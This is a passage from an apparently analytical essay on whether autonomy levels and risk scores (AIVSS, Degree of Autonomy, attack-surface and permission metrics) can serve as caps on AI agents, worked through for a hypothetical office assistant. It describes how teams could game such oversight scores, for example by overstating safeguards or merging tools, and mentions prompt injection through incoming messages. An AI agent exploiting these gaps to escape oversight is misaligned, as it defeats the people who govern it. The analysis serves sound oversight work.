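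If the tools or the environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate, though minor changes can go through faster. The email grant would force a review even though it leaves the autonomy level unchanged. The memory and background grants probably would too, if the certifier counted them as part of the specification. But renewal means judging the whole configuration again, which is the work a total was supposed to save. It also assumes that the developer controls the configuration, whereas many Claude Code users write their own standing permission rules, and an outside body could hardly recertify each setup.

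The essay's proposed test, an *assisted evaluation*, has a different weakness. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a person gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, then more help until it succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure measures an agent's skill as well as its design. If a company replaces the model in an unattended agent with a weaker one, the agent will need more help to pass, so its level will fall, even though it still acts without asking anyone in daily use. The company's least competent agents would therefore qualify most easily under a cap.

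### Separate scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent on four scales and don't combine them. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5 and is adapted from the car levels. *Efficacy* is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, *goal complexity* is how involved a goal it can pursue, and *generality* is how many kinds of task it can handle. They rated four systems that were familiar at the time:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
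|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both have an autonomy score of 3, although AlphaGo can only play Go. The profile shows this difference, which a single autonomy level would hide.

Even so, the profile itself involves some addition. The efficacy score comes from a grid of three degrees of impact (constrained, intermediate, comprehensive) against three environments (simulated, mediated by people, physical). Every score in the grid equals the ordinal rank of the impact plus that of the environment, minus 1, so a constrained agent in the physical world and an intermediate one that acts through people both get a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and say that the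 weights may need adjusting.

For the office assistant, the prompts grant raises autonomy to about A.3, the level at which a system handles most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical ones. The email grant should raise efficacy, but it is unclear by how much. An agent that only observes gets E.0, which seems to fit an assistant that can only read. But ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 without tools because its answers influence people, and the assistant's summaries influence the manager in the same way. Depending on which precedent a rater follows, the email grant either raises the assistant above E.0 or adds little to an existing E.2. None of the four scales covers what an agent remembers between sessions or whether it runs while nobody is watching.

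### Do different people assign the same level?

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored each application on five attributes, with three levels per attribute. Two attributes, actions and environment, concern the agent's impact, and the other three concern oversight. Reading the code costs less than running an agent and carries no risk of harm, but it can't show how an agent behaves once people use it.

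| Attribute | Lowest rung | Middle rung | Highest rung | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access and computing | Isolated container | Internet and local machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (order of steps) | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always asks | Asks whether to stop | Never asks | 0.65 |
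| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

The last column is *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *P* is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same rung for the same application, and *C* is the share expected if they had picked at random, using each rung as often as the raters actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

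Kappa over all attributes was 0.64, which by a common convention counts as substantial agreement. After discussion the researchers settled on 50 scores, of which 25 were on the highest rung, 15 on the middle one and 10 on the lowest. If their separate ratings had the same spread, the agreement expected by chance, *C*, was 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38, so a kappa of 0.64 means pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time.

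The kappa of 0.30 for actions looks far worse, but much of the gap comes from the formula. Eight of the ten applications ended up on the highest level for actions and two on the middle one, which makes *C* 0.68, so a kappa of 0.30 also corresponds to agreement of about 78%. The raters were probably no more careless about actions than about anything else. Nearly all the applications could run arbitrary code, so there was little difference for the scale to capture, and the raters agreed poorly on the few cases that needed judgement. Ten applications are too few to fix any of these figures precisely.

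Cihon and colleagues report that actions were hard to assess because developers can add their own tools or further frameworks, which a reader of AutoGen settings may miss. This is a problem for a cap because new tools are among the most common grants. Observability was also hard to rate because logs that help a developer may be useless to a user.

An agent's settings can also be misleading about its autonomy. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for input after every step, which puts the agent at the lowest autonomy level. But a developer can combine this setting with an automatic reply, so that the agent continues after a delay if nobody answers.

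The five attributes reflect the office assistant's grants little better than the five roles do. The prompts grant moves the assistant up one level on human involvement. The email tool is one more preset tool, so the score for actions does not change. The environment score might rise because the assistant can now reach outsiders, but the raters found that kind of access hard to judge too. The memory and background grants do not change any score.

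The researchers left open whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. The searching agent has more autonomy if it is measured by the number of steps between approvals. But its unsupervised steps only retrieve information, while a single click can place an order. The clicking agent also prompts people more often, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they check prompts less carefully as the number grows. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the answer might depend on which actions need approval. If so, autonomy levels defined by how often an agent seeks approval cannot settle the question.

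Other studies found similar or weaker agreement when people rated actual work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders rated how much people had delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They chose the same level half the time and never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, was 0.65. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had 52 AI experts rate what level of human involvement was feasible for various work tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which also measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.51, even though extra reviews kept the ratings for each task close together.

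Small disagreements between coders have little effect on a research average, but they can decide whether an agent exceeds a cap. At that rate of agreement, if one coder puts an agent at level 4 and the cap is 3, there is about an even chance that a second coder would choose a different level. The coders in the delegation study settled every disagreement by discussion, but in a company, the team that wants the agent might take part in that discussion.

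Raters can agree much more closely when the material is easier. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers sorted developers' written answers by how much AI autonomy the developers would accept, and their weighted kappa was 0.94 on a sample of 67 of the 448 participants. The coders presumably had little to infer, since the developers had stated in words how much autonomy they would accept. A rater looking at a working agent has to use settings, tools and habits to work out how much autonomy it has been given.

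### Objections to a single ladder

Some critics doubt that autonomy levels can rank machines at all. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, point out that "autonomy" can mean *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage without help, or *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more without help than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have been so costly. A machine can also have more freedom than its abilities justify. If one machine is more self-sufficient and another is more self-directed, there may be no fact about which has the higher level.

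In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the Defense Department had paid for and judged them counter-productive. The board said they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also said they implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when its functions change from moment to moment and each can divide the work differently. According to the board, Sheridan's levels had been a vocabulary for describing the interaction at a given time, and the armed services had misread them as a development plan. In a briefing, the board recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

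Autonomy levels also change with the function in office work. The assistant may be at level 4 while it sorts the inbox and at level 1 for a letter to a supplier a minute later. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, similarly notes that programmers often work at several levels in a day. He separates how far one agent goes alone from how many agents run together, because a single level can't describe both. He still puts his six levels on one scale, since coordination only becomes important near the top.

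Researchers who study operators disagree about how well models built on levels predict behavior. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that these models may not describe how people behave with complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. Wickens (2017), one of the model's originators, replies in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others answers part of the criticism about its usefulness for design.

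The better defence of autonomy ladders is that they were never meant to produce the totals a cap needs. One reason Cihon and colleagues give for measuring autonomy is that it helps allocate accountability and liability between users and developers. The driving automation levels do this well. The line between levels 3 and 4 determines whether a driver has to be ready to take over, and it can do so without anyone knowing how large the step is. Bradshaw and colleagues give another reason when they insist that only people can be held responsible for what a machine does.

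A company could use the five roles in this way without setting any ceiling. At level 4, the manager is responsible for the actions they approved, and whoever wrote the list of routine actions is responsible for those that went through without a prompt. None of the five roles includes noticing mistakes while the assistant runs unwatched, so the company would have to assign someone to do that.

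## Risk-weighted scores, computed for one agent

The five user roles covered only one of the office assistant's four grants. A risk-weighted score can cover more because it combines ratings of several features. Two formulas published in 2026 are simple enough to calculate by hand for the assistant.

### From software flaws to agents

Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* calls the de facto standard. An assessor answers standard questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attack needs a login or a user's cooperation, and how badly it would damage the affected system and others connected to it. A calculator turns the answers into a *base score*. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 and above as critical.

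The base score describes how bad and how easy an attack would be, but not how likely anyone is to try it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. It sorted both sets of scores into categories and found that they agreed no more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.00). The disagreement doesn't mean that either system is wrong, since they measure different things, but risk depends on both. IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* repeats advice from FIRST, which publishes CVSS, that a score alone should not replace a full risk assessment.

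OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, has extended CVSS to agents in the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 was released in March 2026 (Huang 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that a flaw does more harm in a system that can plan, use tools and remember. A database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but far worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

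The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full), and then makes two calculations:

Uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10, and the ratings determine how much of that gap the agent fills. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the threat is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

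### The assistant's AIVSS score

An AIVSS score belongs to a flaw in an agent, so the office assistant needs one. The obvious candidate is its exposure to prompt injection through incoming messages. Suppose an assessor gives this flaw a base score of 5.0 and uses the default threat multiplier of 0.97, with no credit for safeguards. Under OWASP's scoring guide, the ten ratings could look like this:

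| Feature | Before | After four grants | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0.5 | Routine actions no longer need approval |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | The assistant can send as well as read |
| Natural language | 1 | 1 | Plain-language requests drive the tools |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | Mail and calendar inform its decisions |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 | The same request can lead to different actions |
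| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Logs show actions but not the reasons for them |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 | Memory now lasts across sessions |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0 | It uses one fixed account |
| Other agents | 0 | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | It can't change its own settings |
| **Sum** | **3.0** | **4.5** | |

Before the grants, the uplift is 5 × 0.30 × 0.97, or about 1.5, and the score is 6.5 (medium). After the grants, the uplift is about 2.2 and the score is 7.2 (high). With any two of the memory, email and prompts grants, the score is 6.9, so under a rule against high scores the company would have to refuse the third, however harmless it looked, which is how a cap should work.

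The weights are less convincing. Each half-step in a rating adds 0.24 points whichever feature it concerns, so longer memory adds as much as the power to email strangers. Background execution adds nothing, since none of the ten features covers whether anyone is present while the agent runs. OWASP tells assessors to consider interaction effects when they reassess a system, but the formula has no term for interactions between the ten features.

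The base score, which the example has held at 5.0, could reflect some of this. OWASP asks assessors to judge damage to other systems by everything the agent can reach with its tools, and an assistant that can send mail can leak what it reads. If the assessor raised the base score to 7.0, the final score would be 8.3. That revision adds 1.1 points, while the three scored grants together added 0.7. It also counts the email tool twice, once in the base score and once under tools.

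How much a grant adds to the score also depends on how serious the flaw already was. Base scores in OWASP's ten worked examples run from 2.1 to 9.4. A half-step adds 0.38 at the bottom of that range and 0.03 at the top, because little room is left below 10. This hardly matters when AIVSS is used as intended, to decide which flaws to fix first, since a flaw at 9.4 is already near the front of the queue. Under a cap, however, new permissions would count least for the agents with the worst flaws.

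### How far the ratings can move

Careful assessors could easily disagree with the table. The scoring guide gives self-modification a 1 only if an agent can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code. But in OWASP's worked example of a poisoned memory, an agent gets a 1 because it changes its own knowledge base by retrieving from it. Following that example would triple what the memory grant adds to the assistant's score. The autonomy score is just as debatable. The guide reserves 0.5 for agents that act alone only on non-critical work, and an email to a supplier may or may not count as non-critical. Giving both features a 1 raises the assistant's score to 7.9, an increase as large as the one from the grants themselves.

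Assessors may still agree on the broad category. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVSS to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments, and tests with eight raters whether independent experts arrive at the same severity bands. Even full agreement on the bands would not help much in applying a cap, because the medium band is nearly three points wide. Two assessors can both rate a threat medium while their scores differ by several times the amount that one grant counts toward the cap.

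The score depends heavily on the version of the formula. In the same study, Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averages the base score and the sum of the ten ratings, then applies the same two multipliers. One of their threats, the reuse of a valid payment authorisation, had a base score of 8.9 and ratings that summed to 4, which gave 6.3, or medium. With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives 9.3, or critical. If the office assistant's ratings carried over, it would have scored 3.9 before its grants and 4.6 after them under version 0.5, instead of 6.5 and 7.2. A company with a limit of 7.0 in its policy would have found its agents much closer to the limit after the update, even though no agent had changed.

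OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because equal steps in the score need not mean equal differences in harm. The same objection applies to the formula's inputs, because the formula averages ten ratings that the AIVSS report format describes as ordinal. If "limited" were labeled 0.3 instead of 0.5, the order of the three ratings would be the same, but the memory grant would raise the score by more than twice as much as the email grant, because it goes from "limited" to "full" while the email grant goes from "absent" to "limited". The assistant would score 6.1 before the grants and 6.7 after them, both in the medium band.

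It is also unclear which score to cap, because the ten ratings depend on the flaw as well as on the agent, so an agent with ten known flaws has ten scores. Adding them up makes no more sense than averaging them. Taking the highest is more defensible, but then a grant that worsens a lesser flaw doesn't raise the agent's score until that flaw becomes the worst one. A companion scheme in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* is closer to what a cap requires, because organisations rate the whole system's autonomy and influence once, and again after significant changes. But that rating is one input to a decision about which flaws to fix first, so it isn't a total either.

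### Safeguards that outweigh the grants

The mitigation factor affects the score more than anything else the team can claim. If the company persuades the assessor that its safeguards are strong, the assistant's score after all four grants falls from 7.2 to 4.8, well below the 6.5 it had before any of them. Credit for partial safeguards lowers it to 6.0. The same credit for strong safeguards would have lowered the original score to 4.3, so the grants still raise the score on a like-for-like comparison. But a cap applies to the latest score, so a team that has used up its allowance can get more by persuading the assessor that its safeguards are stronger.

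Strong safeguards also limit every score to 6.7, because no score can exceed 10 before the last step, which multiplies it by 0.67. An agent with the worst possible flaw and a rating of 1 on every feature would therefore score medium. A company that forbids high and critical scores would never refuse a grant to a team whose claim of strong safeguards had been accepted.

OWASP tries to prevent abuse by making 1.0 the default and requiring evidence for anything lower. Strong safeguards must be validated and consistently enforceable in real operation. Evidence is mixed on whether assessors can apply such a distinction reliably. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 60% of the controls, and their ratings for all but one of the rest differed by a single level.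 Most disagreements concerned controls that a document described but that no inspectable file or setting confirmed. For example, a project might document a vulnerability scan but not set a failed scan to block a release.

The assistant's daily log review is a control of this kind. A written procedure exists, but nothing stops the agent if nobody opens the log. An assessor who rates the procedure as a strong safeguard rather than a partial one lowers the score by 1.1 points, nearly as much as five half-steps add. The researchers settled doubtful cases by taking the lower strength rating, and a company that used AIVSS as a cap would need the same rule.

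The threat multiplier can also lower the score, but by less. If the team successfully argues that nobody has demonstrated an attack on this particular assistant, the multiplier falls to 0.5 and the score after the grants falls to 6.1. An assessor should reject this argument, because hidden instructions in messages are a well-documented attack on other agents and take no special skill to copy.

### The Degree of Autonomy score

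Narayanan and Nagaraj rate the whole agent, which suits a cap better. Their *Degree of Autonomy* score has three inputs.

*Impact* runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one that advises a person who makes the decision gets 5, and one that trades or grants credit without confirmation gets 10. *Autonomy* runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The *tools* input is a sum of weights, one for each tool:

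| Kind of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Internal dashboard |
| Reads external data | 1 | Market data feed |
| Writes, reversibly | 2.5 | Drafting a document |
| Writes, irreversibly | 5 | Wire transfer |

The tool sum stops at 20, however many tools the agent has. The score is then:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in tier 1, which gets the strictest treatment. Those that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in tier 2, and the rest are in tier 3.

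The office assistant starts with two internal reading tools, which have a combined weight of 1, and an autonomy rating of 1. An impact of 3 seems fair for an agent that reads a manager's correspondence. The email grant adds a weight of 5 because an email to an outsider can't be recalled. The prompts grant raises autonomy to 3, the rating for agents whose logs a person reviews daily. The memory and background grants don't change any of these values.

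| Version of the assistant | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 |
| After the grants | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.8 | 3 |
| After the grants, re-rated | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16.8 | 2 |

The score more than triples, but the assistant stays well within the lowest tier. The last row scores the same assistant as a stricter reviewer might. An agent that can send a contract to a stranger could reasonably get an impact of 6. If nobody reads the daily log and the agent only escalates exceptions, its autonomy is 4. Those two judgements add 9 points, compared with 5.6 from the grants. Reducing the impact to 5 gives 14.4 and puts the assistant back in tier 3.

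The tier determines how much testing an agent gets. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, tier 1 agents must pass tests with hostile instructions, while tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. On the first rating, the assistant would skip the tests with hostile instructions, which matter most for an agent that reads emails from strangers at night.

Because this formula multiplies impact by autonomy, removing prompts adds more points for an agent that can do more damage, which is an improvement on AIVSS. Removing the assistant's prompts adds 3.6 points at an impact of 3 and 7.2 at an impact of 6. But the formula adds the points for tools separately, so the email tool adds 2.0 points whether or not a person approves each message. The score reflects the danger of combining the email tool with no approval only if someone remembers to raise the impact rating when the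 assistant gets the tool.

### Can more tools raise an agent's tier?

The simple formula ranked the read-only indexer, which has sixty tools, above the collateral agent. With the cap on the tool sum and the blending weights, the indexer scores 9.2 (tier 3) and the collateral agent 15.8 (tier 2). This order is clearly better, because a long list of harmless tools no longer makes an agent look as risky as a trading system.

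Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier. They argue that the tool term contributes at most 0.4 × 20, or 8 points, less than the 15.2 needed to reach tier 2. This shows that tools can't lift an agent out of tier 3 if the rest of its score is close to zero, but it doesn't cover an agent whose impact and autonomy already put it near a boundary.

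Take an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4. Without tools it scores 12, which puts it in tier 3. Forty internal reading tools bring the tool sum to 20 and the score to 20, which moves it to tier 2. Sixteen of these tools are enough to move it, with a score of 15.2. For tier 3 agents, the claim holds only when impact times autonomy is below 12. It also fails for some agents just below the upper boundary.

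In the same paper's simulated bank, the tool term raises seven of the 17 agents by one tier. For example, the capital reporting agent, AG-03, has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4, which give it 24 points and would put it in tier 2. Its tools add 5 points, and the total of 29 puts it in tier 1. This need not be a defect, since an agent with several irreversible tools probably deserves a higher tier, and the paper doesn't list each agent's tools. But the guarantee against inflated tool counts is weaker than claimed.

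The cap causes a worse problem for anyone who wants to use the score as a budget. Four irreversible tools fill the allowance of 20, so a fifth adds nothing to the score. The sixty-tool indexer is also at the limit, so a bank could give it a wire transfer tool and its score would stay at 9.2 until somebody revised the impact rating. Even at the maximum impact of 10, with a person approving each action, the score would be 6 + 8, or 14. An agent that can move money, place trades and decide on credit would be in the lowest tier because of its confirmation prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt that such prompts reduce risk that much.

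Teams can also lower the tool sum by combining tools. If the agent with forty reading tools got them through one combined tool, its tool sum would drop from 20 to 0.5 and its score from 20 to 12.2, which would put it back in tier 3. AIVSS is less vulnerable to this because assessors rate the breadth and privilege of the tools as a whole instead of counting them.

### Discounts for volume and a separate floor

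A logarithm stops large counts from dominating a score more smoothly than a cap on one input does. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses one in an index of how deeply an organisation has adopted AI. It calculates an "autonomy mass" from the number of steps an agent takes without its user and the hours it runs alone, then multiplies the score by 1 + γ ln(1 + autonomy mass), where γ is a constant that the organisation sets. The first ten units of autonomy mass add about 2.4γ to the multiplier, but the next ten add only about 0.65γ.

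Discounting long runs makes sense for measuring adoption, since a twenty-hour run shouldn't swamp everything else, but it would make a poor cap on risk. The last hours of an unattended run are no safer than the first, yet they would use up the least allowance. The discount would also reward concentration, because one agent with an autonomy mass of 20 would use up less allowance than two agents with 10 each. Rajah's group also gives less weight to work that resembles earlier work, so the assistant's nightly sorting of the inbox would soon count for almost nothing. One advantage of their index over the other two formulas is that it counts background execution.

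Any weighted sum lets a good result on one feature make up for a bad one on another. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* shows one way to limit this. The scheme scores an agent's conduct over its last 50 actions and widens or narrows its permissions accordingly. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. An agent with zero on safety and full marks on everything else would still score 80 out of 100, which on score alone would put it in the "trusted" tier, where agents may execute and modify things. The scheme therefore also sets a minimum safety score and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its total.

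The floor fixes the worst case but doesn't determine how the safety rating is set. In AWS's scheme, the more often operators reject an agent's proposed actions, the lower its safety rating can be. If they reject 30%, the rating can be at most 70. A manager who reads each proposal carefully and rejects some will lower the rating, so the same agent could earn more permissions under an inattentive manager who approves everything.

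### Who sets the ratings

The largest changes in both of the assistant's scores came from judgements rather than grants. In the Degree of Autonomy score, raising the impact rating by one point adds 2.4 points at an autonomy of 4, more than an irreversible tool adds. The business owner proposes that rating, and the risk officer who countersigns it may know much less about the agent. The tool list is harder to fudge because, in the proposed system, software reads it from the agent's configuration files, but someone still has to decide whether each tool is reversible.

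OWASP separates the roles more clearly. A security lead runs the assessment and checks the inputs, and a committee drawn from security, privacy and engineering classifies the agent before release. But the committee relies on the developers to explain how the agent works and which safeguards it has. Developers who want the release approved can get a lower score without lying, by describing the log review as the procedure specifies it rather than as it is done in practice. Regulators had the same problem when they let banks set some of their own risk weights.

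Independent raters would reduce the bias, but nobody has checked the weights they would apply against actual harm. OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong safeguards a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report results. In December 2025 it also surveyed contributors about which agent risks they considered most severe. The average ratings of the ten risks spanned only 31% of the available range, which OWASP takes as support for a weighted score with many factors. Yet the formula weights its ten features equally, and a survey of opinions can't show whether persistent memory causes as much loss as a sending tool. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the limit of 20 for their simulation and say a real bank should calibrate it on operational data. AWS offers its percentages as a starting template.

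In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested how much the choice of scoring method matters by scoring 13 open-source agents in two ways. One method used six inputs, including the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool and how long its memory lasts. The other was based on penalties. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even so, the researchers conclude that the boundaries between risk categories still need human calibration. Either method would do for sorting a long list of agents into a rough order of concern. But a cap is also a boundary, so an agent near it could pass under one method and fail under the other.

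Dutta and Moharir offer their score as a way to sort agents for review, not as a replacement for expert judgement. The part of their system that worked best compares two versions of an agent's recorded permissions, without using weights, and reports what changed, such as a new tool, a removed approval step or a longer memory. They made 33 such changes to the records of the 13 agents, and the comparison identified the right kind of change every time. Comparing records like these would have flagged the office assistant's memory grant, which the Degree of Autonomy score missed.

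## Counts and running times from agents in use

A company can compare two records of an agent's permissions without assigning weights. The agent's harness can also log every tool call and confirmation prompt, and time every run. The company could therefore use settings and logs, instead of assessors' ratings, to calculate the total it holds under the cap. Anyone with access to the same files could check the arithmetic, and the team asking for a grant would have less to dispute.

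Some supervision leaves no record, though. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a harness setting that operators adjust for each task and tool, and lists three common ways of involving a person. With approval before execution, the agent stops before every consequential action. With review after execution, it acts, then shows a person the result. With escalation, it runs until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. The office assistant started with approval before every action, and the prompts grant replaced that with escalation for non-routine actions and a daily review of the log. The harness can count the prompts it shows, but it can't record whether the manager read the log.

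### Ways into a system

Security researchers had to choose between counting and weighting long before AI agents. A system's *attack surface* is the set of ways an attacker can enter it and cause damage. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing compared versions of a system by counting "attack opportunities" instead of bugs. The more opportunities a system exposes, the more likely someone is to attack it.

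Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, call a plain count misleading because it treats every opening as equal. They look at three kinds of opening: methods (pieces of the program that take in data or send it out), channels (such as network connections) and stored data that an attacker can also reach. Each opening contributes its *damage potential* divided by the *effort* an attacker needs to use it. The attack surface is then three separate sums:

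(Σ damage ÷ effort over methods, Σ damage ÷ effort over channels, Σ damage ÷ effort over stored data)

For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access an attacker must first obtain. Their calculation for the methods of Courier, a mail server, runs as follows:

| Privilege of the method | Access an attacker needs | Methods | Damage ÷ effort | Total |
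|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the machine (5) | None (1) | 56 | 5 | 280 |
| Full control of the machine (5) | A login (3) | 31 | 1.67 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary user (3) | A login (3) | 142 | 1 | 142 |

These terms add up to about 474 for Courier, although the paper prints 522. A rival server, Cyrus, gets 383.6, so it looks safer than Courier with either total. Under a cap of 500, however, Courier would pass with 474 and fail with 522.

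The sums for methods, channels and stored data stay separate. Cyrus does better on methods and stored data, and Courier does better on channels. An administrator worried about an intruder taking over the machine should look at the methods, while one worried about open connections should look at the channels. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is a journal version of this work.

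The researchers chose the values of 5, 3 and 1 by their own judgement, and tested how much the choice mattered on two file servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have 107 and 109 entry and exit points. They kept the order of the privilege and access levels fixed and changed only the distance between neighbouring levels.

| Distance between privilege levels | Distance between access levels | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
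|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 17 | 6 | 1,785.3 | 1,672.1 |

Wu-FTPD looks worse on the first line and ProFTPD on the second, though neither program has changed. This is a real software example of the relabelling problem of ordinal scales. Manadhata and colleagues advise choosing a medium distance for privileges and a medium or high one for access, so that both influence the result. That is reasonable advice for using the metric, but it gives no reason to believe one ranking over the other. When one system has many more openings, as Courier has, almost any choice of numbers gives the same order.

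For the office assistant, the metric detects what the five user roles missed. Persistent memory is stored data that an outsider can influence by sending a message, so granting it raises the sum for stored data. The sending tool adds an exit point, which raises the sum for methods. The prompts and background grants add no method, channel or stored data, so they do not change any of the three sums.

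### Permissions held and permissions used

Large cloud platforms let administrators grant very specific permissions, such as the right to delete one kind of file. Microsoft counts more than 40,000 of these permissions across its own platform, Amazon's and Google's. It classes over half of them as high-risk and reports that 1% are in use.

Its *Permission Creep Index* was meant to express this excess as one number from 0 to 100 for each account, whether a person or a program holds it. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* defines the index as a comparison of permissions granted with permissions used. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* names two factors, the high-risk permissions that an account holds but doesn't use and the number of resources it can reach, but gives no equation for combining them. Scores up to 33 are low, those from 34 to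 67 are medium, and higher ones are high, which means the account has many unused high-risk permissions and can reach many resources.

Microsoft also describes the index as a measure of how much damage an account can do, which fits the formula poorly because a permission to delete customer records is just as destructive if the account uses it daily. The index is better suited to finding permissions the account doesn't need, a problem known as privilege creep. If the assistant's email tool sat idle for three months, the company should probably remove it. If the assistant sends twenty emails a night, the tool adds nothing to the excess, although it would be just as useful to an attacker.

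A cap based on the index would also be easy to satisfy. Employees won't use hundreds of permissions just to improve a score, but a team could schedule an agent to use each of its permissions once a night in some harmless way. The agent would then appear to need all of them.

Microsoft stopped selling the product that displayed the index in April 2025 and retired it that November. In its *Release notes archive*, Microsoft also announced the removal of the index from the recommendations in another product, Defender for Cloud. Defender for Cloud still makes recommendations about inactive accounts, but it looks back 90 days instead of 45. An administrator can act more easily on a report that an account has been inactive for 90 days than on a score of 58.

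### Decisions that wait for a person

A ratio can describe supervision more directly than a list of permissions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose one for agents that design molecules and run chemistry experiments:

Human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

A *mandatory gate* is a point where the ordinary workflow can't continue until a person acts. Monitoring, reading the log afterwards, setting limits at the start and having an emergency stop available don't count. AutoLabs, which writes instructions for laboratory equipment, has a gate because a person must verify the instructions before the equipment runs.

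Suppose the office assistant makes 40 consequential decisions a day and at first asks about all of them, so its rate is 1. After the prompts grant, it asks about only the four non-routine ones, and the rate falls to 0.1, as it should. If the assistant then takes on another 40 routine decisions, the rate halves to 0.05 without any new grant. If it instead gets the sending tool, and the company requires approval for each of ten emails a day, it asks about 14 of 50 decisions and the rate rises to 0.28. By this measure the assistant has become less autonomous, even though it can now email strangers.

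That is a fair description of its autonomy, since the emails do wait for the manager. The example shows why a limit on autonomy can't substitute for a limit on harm. Li and colleagues avoid this confusion by separately requiring that the share of unsafe or invalid episodes stay below a chosen maximum. They also keep a four-level ladder alongside the rate.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) combines two ratios into a score for agents that manage supply chains. The *initiative rate* is the share of tasks that the agent created rather than received. The *consultation rate* is the share of tasks on which it asked for advice or approval.

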